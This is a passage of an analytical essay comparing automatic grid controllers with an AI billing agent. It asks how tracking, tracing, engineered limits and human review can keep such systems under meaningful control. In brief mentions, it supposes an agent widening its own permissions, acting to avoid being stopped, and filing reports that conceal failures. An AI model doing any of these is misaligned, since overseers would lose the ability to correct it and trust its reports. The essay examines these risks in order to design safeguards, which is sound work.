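In the worked example, the controller responded properly to its meter, but the frozen reading no longer matched conditions on the line, so the policy alone failed to track the facts. The whole system tracked them better because it included a second meter, a warning about the mismatch and an operator with a written procedure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to the whole system, including people, and accept a reasonable threshold of reliability instead of perfection.

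Some reasons are missing from the controller's inputs, which may not show, for example, that a hospital depends on a particular line. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can also change the surroundings, such as by giving self-driving cars separate lanes so that they never meet cyclists. An operating envelope that bars the controller from disconnecting customers protects the hospital in the same way.

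Tracing does not require anyone to follow each decision. An engineer who has simulated all 4,096 settings of 12 capacitors and reactors knows what the controller can do to the grid, regardless of how its neural network works. But that engineer, or the manager who approved the envelope, must also accept accountability for the result. After Brazil's 2023 blackout, the grid operator and the regulator disputed who was responsible for the unreliable plant models.

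The operator on shift has a duty too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots who rely on automatic collision avoidance, which they can override. Before the flight, a pilot should check, personally or through others, that the aircraft will allow the actions they may need to take. If the design makes this check impossible, responsibility moves to the designers. A control room operator should likewise be able to check at the start of a shift that the fallback is ready and the disconnect switch works.

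A controller with a small envelope can therefore meet both conditions even though nobody can follow its reasoning. A controller that may rearrange ten substations is much harder to defend, because nobody can check every layout beforehand. Adding a stop button is not enough to meet either condition.

### The same test for a billing agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out tasks with many steps using software tools. Suppose an online retailer with 200,000 customers has one maintain its billing system. The agent writes, tests and releases code, issues refunds, and manages the system's staff accounts. Its task today is to stop the system from charging customers twice when a payment times out.

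| On the grid | For the billing agent | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable limits | Has some: caps on refunds, deletions and spending | A meter for whether the code is right |
| Known fallback | Has one: the previous version and a copy of the database | Undoing effects outside the company |
| Spare capacity held in advance | Could have it: small first releases, delayed refunds | A reserve against leaked data |
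| Independent protection | Has some: database permissions, bank limits | Protection against harm that nobody has defined |
| Trained people with legal authority | Could have trained reviewers with power inside the company | Authority over other companies, without new law |
| Shared investigation of failures | Could have it, by agreement or by law | An exact replay once the supplier has retired the model |

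A grid line has a limit in megawatts and a meter that shows how close the flow is to that limit. The retailer can similarly cap refunds per day, but no meter shows whether new code charges the right amount. If the code drops the tax on 2 per cent of orders, every figure the company watches may look normal for weeks. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this problem is inherent in the technology because developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures beforehand.

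The fallback is partly easier than on a grid, because the billing software keeps running when the agent stops and staff can return to the previous version within minutes. But returning to it doesn't recall an email or a refund that has already gone out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats such outside effects, which remain after a system is restored, as a separate type of failure.

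The N-1 rule makes grid operators hold capacity in reserve. The retailer could keep a similar margin by releasing each change to 1 per cent of customers first. If a fault overcharged each customer by €10, catching it at that stage would limit the cost to €20,000 instead of €2 million. Staged releases would be slower, though, and speed is much of the reason for using an agent. No equivalent of the N-1 rule requires the retailer to keep the margin.

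A relay takes its own measurement of the current and trips the line regardless of what the controller has calculated. A bank that refuses any payment above a set sum is just as independent of the agent. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a different kind of protection that Anthropic has added to its coding agent, a classifier that reviews each action before it runs and looks for destructive ones, such as deleting many files. The classifier is closer to a safety filter than to a relay because it has to judge what counts as destructive. The billing agent also manages access rights, so it could widen its own permissions unless the retailer blocks it from changing them. An AI system might also act to avoid being stopped, which grid controls were not designed to handle.

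The people overseeing the systems also differ. Control room operators are certified, and power plants must follow their instructions. When several operators must coordinate, operating rules name the lead in advance, as Mussi, Metelli and colleagues note in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*. The billing agent's overseer may be the employee who asked for the fix and wants it finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving oversight to someone who does not benefit from approving the output. The retailer could do this right away, but its payment provider would have no duty to follow that person's instructions.

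After the Iberian blackout, 49 experts investigated and published their findings. A retailer whose AI agent overcharges customers, however, can fix the fault quietly, so other companies using the same model learn nothing from it. Shared investigation would be especially useful for AI agents because one model may serve thousands of companies. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents' own reports can conceal failures, so investigators would need the raw log of actions.

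Unlike the grid controller, the agent can usually wait. An overloaded line trips whether or not anyone is ready, but staff can often refund double-charged customers by hand and leave the fix until Monday. The time test therefore seldom forces the retailer to let the agent act alone.

### Watching people or engineered limits

Recent experiments support the view that engineered limits and fallbacks are more trustworthy than a person watching. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each supervised a coding agent through six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it had a defect that the checks missed. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

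Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round. In the second round, after seeing their first results, they fixed 18 of 35. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill in the programming language helped, but experience with AI agents did not. A quarter of the participants missed even the easiest silent defect, which was in a billing task.

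Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Checking everything works badly too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

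Outside the laboratory, many people stop checking what an AI agent does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. Anthropic concludes that its automatic check is safer than how a typical user handles the prompts, though it is judging its own product. Experienced users may also supervise differently from new ones. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic data in which experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent in 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. The data do not measure whether they interrupted at the right moments.

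The coding experiment also supports the opposing view, that limits work only where someone can specify the harm in advance. The automatic checks, by design, caught none of the 71 silent defects, while people fixed 28 of them.

The two kinds of safeguard can also reinforce each other. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an alarm makes people more careful only briefly. The retailer could use its caps to decide when a person looks closely, for example by sending a reviewer any release that changes total refunds by more than 5 per cent.

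Reviewers' time then becomes part of the agent's cost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. A retailer with 1,000 changes a month would need 392 reviews with the first system and 296 with the second.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that overseeing agents also wears down the skills that oversight requires, which is Bainbridge's argument applied to AI. They answer the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The remedies they suggest include planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. This would be a bad idea in a live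 control room but is much safer with billing code, which has no effect until someone releases it.

Most of this evidence comes from short tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research has only begun to examine how people oversee AI in real work. The grid's experience still suggests that fixed limits should cover harms the retailer can state as a number or a forbidden action, while reviewers should spend their time checking whether the code gives customers what they are owed.

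### Green's criticism of oversight policies

If people often fail as overseers, a law that requires human oversight may do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green (2021) makes this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require human discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight.

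Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges departed from the advice of risk-scoring software, they often did so to detain defendants it had recommended for release. Second, the policies give false reassurance and shift blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man over a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

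Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it. How much to automate would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. By this standard, a well-tested controller could switch capacitors without an operator's approval. The billing agent could correct a double charge, but a person should decide whether to close the account of a customer who has fallen ill and stopped paying.

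One reply is that overseers fail when they lack what the job requires. Faas and colleagues summarise *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) as setting out four requirements for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the system and situation, control over their own state (not being exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. An employee who approves the agent's fiftieth request late on a Friday may have the power to intervene but lack the other three.

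Grid operators also have an advantage over the judges in Green's evidence, because they can compare two meters and know within a minute that one is wrong. A judge cannot check a prediction about what a defendant will do next year. The billing agent's reviewer is in between, able to check one case quickly with a test payment but not all the others.

Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, for instance by having people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But Green doubts that this can fully solve the problem, because organisations adopt algorithms that outperform people and then ask people to check them. Even perfect oversight would not justify a system that should not exist. The replies show that oversight can work under the right conditions, but they do not weaken Green's demand for evidence. A retailer that names human review as a safeguard should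 know how many of ten planted faults its reviewers catch, just as a control room should know whether its teams can secure the grid in 30 minutes.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much larger handover. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken in a February interview of wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. According to the article, he had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam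 Altman of OpenAI called for people to have agency over the future. Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek article, that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task from beginning to end. He opposed the first and wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes. He thought more autonomy in tasks would often save lives, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes his examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. But he also saw reasons to slow or stop some uses, such as AI that develops more powerful AI without enough supervision.

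Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

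On electricity grids, people can govern a task that an automatic system completes, even when lives are at stake. Automatic load shedding cuts power to districts within seconds, and nobody approves it at that moment. But it follows an order of districts that people chose beforehand and can change.

The distinction is harder to apply when small decisions add up. Suppose the billing agent also closes the accounts of customers who pay late. Each closure is a completed task, but if nobody sets the rules or reviews the results, after a year the agent has in effect made the retailer's policy on debt. The published accounts of Amodei's reply do not make clear when a series of tasks becomes government, and the quoted statements by Wang and Altman do not specify which decisions must stay with people.

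Tracking and tracing are a more practical test because someone must name the reasons the system has to respond to (tracking) and the person who understands its effects (tracing). A grid company can name the engineer who simulated all 4,096 settings. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources. Nobody could test such a system's effects across a whole society as the engineer did for the grid, so it would be very hard to find a person who met the tracing condition.
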